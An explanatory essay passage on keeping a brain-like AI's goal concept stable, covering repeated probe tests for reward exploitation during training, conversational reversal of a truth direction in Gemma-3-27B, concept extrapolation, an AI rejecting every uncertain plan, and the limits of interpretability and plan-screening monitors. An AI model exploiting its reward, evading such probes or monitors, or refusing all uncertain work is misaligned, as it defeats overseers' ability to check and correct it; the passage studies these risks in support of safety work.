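The designers could watch for this by repeating their tests while the AI learns. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes such a procedure for a model that may be learning to exploit flaws in its reward. At each stage of training, the researchers show it the same problems with the same proposed solutions. Because the material never changes, a change in the probe's reading must come from the model. For the same reason, Byrnes's designers should show their AI a fixed set of villages instead of relying on whatever plans it is making. Repeated tests would detect drift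 in familiar situations, but they wouldn't show how the AI applies the concept to something new.

A model's representation of a concept can also shift within one conversation, without any training. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma-3-27B that separated true answers to basic questions from false ones. After the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave a few examples, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. They then looked for a direction that worked both with and without the opposite-day prompt. The one they found still reversed when they replayed a conversation in which the model talked about chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The scores reversed for questions about the conversation's subject but stayed roughly the same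 for basic science questions.

Stories that were plainly fiction had much less effect than conversations in which the model seemed to be playing a part, so an AI might pass the test with the novel and fail the same kind of test after a long conversation playing the politician. The causal tests also need repeating, because adding the same direction at different points in a conversation sometimes had opposite effects on the model's answers. The changes were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of the model and slight in a 4-billion one, so testing a small AI may give designers too much confidence in a larger one.

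### When the parts of a concept come apart

Even if the concept doesn't move, the things associated with it may stop occurring together. This is a main reason Byrnes called his plan mediocre. For example, someone whose mind runs on a computer might have friends and satisfying work but no body, and the AI would have to decide whether that counts as human flourishing.

Lovering and Pavlick gave their networks a much simpler problem of this kind. During training, each invented word always went with one colour and one combination of shapes and layout. When the colours no longer matched, the networks that had already learned from ordinary pictures went by shape about half the time. As with Yudkowsky's smiley faces, the training examples fitted both rules equally well.

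Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, calls extending a concept to such cases *concept extrapolation*. Byrnes divides the task into noticing that a concept is breaking down and deciding what to do about it. He is cautiously optimistic about the first part. When a concept breaks down, detectors that usually agree might start to disagree, or the AI's estimate of a plan's value might swing back and forth as it considers different aspects of the plan.

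He doesn't know a good way to decide what the AI should do next. It could reject every plan it was unsure about, but then it might never do anything, and its programmers would probably make it less cautious until it became useful. A monitor could stop the AI and let people judge the difficult case, but they would then have to work out what the AI was thinking from billions of neuron activations.

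The AI could also *want* to ask for guidance, as a helpful person would. But "asking for guidance" is a concept too, and what counts as asking could become unclear when the supervisor is drunk or the AI asks a leading question. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argues that an AI that wanted to be helpful would also want to correct its mistakes about what helpfulness requires. Byrnes doubts this, because the AI would judge those corrections using its own ideas of what people want, and those ideas could drift as well. Armstrong appears more hopeful that the problem can be solved.

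### Four cautions about reading the network

Most of these checks depend on interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity means. Byrnes supports this research, but he has met a number of people who expect it to make brain-like AGI safe. In the 2026 revision of his introduction to the subject, he gave four reasons for caution:

- Some entries in the world model may resist understanding, like the thousands of habits that make a salesperson charming.
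- If one entry takes careful study, designers would still have millions of others to deal with.
- The AI keeps learning, so they would have to keep pausing it to study it again.
- While they did, a less careful company could run its AI at full speed.

The number of entries matters less for this plan than for a complete reading of the AI's mind, because the designers need only one concept. They can also avoid goals whose concepts they can't understand. But when they check what a pattern connects to, they find other entries that have no labels either.

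One commenter suggested simulating the AI's plans in its own world model and rejecting any that killed an unusual number of people. Byrnes asked the commenter to imagine a world model with 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections, in which a plan is a list of a few thousand node numbers, and asked how anyone could tell from the list whether the plan would kill 200 million people. He also estimated that a person consults and changes their world model about five times a second, or 432,000 times a day. Automatic screening could keep up with that rate, but someone would first have to find the nodes that represent people and death, which is the same problem as finding "human flourishing".

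A more ambitious reply is that people might decode the whole world model at once. All parts of a mind must use the same model, so its entries may share a format that people could learn to read. Evidence from language models so far supports this idea only weakly. After researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its output about the tower reflected the new location, but its output about Rome didn't mention the tower.

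*Research Agenda* proposes building a world model that people can read easily and that isn't part of an agent. People could then use its knowledge to work on alignment without studying an AI that was learning and acting at the same time. But a critic of interpretable AI expects it to require far more human labour than systems nobody can read, which would leave its builders exposed to the competitors Byrnes worries about. The commenter who proposed screening the AI's plans preferred an embargo on superintelligence research. If governments could enforce one, careful designers would have time to stop and repeat their tests.
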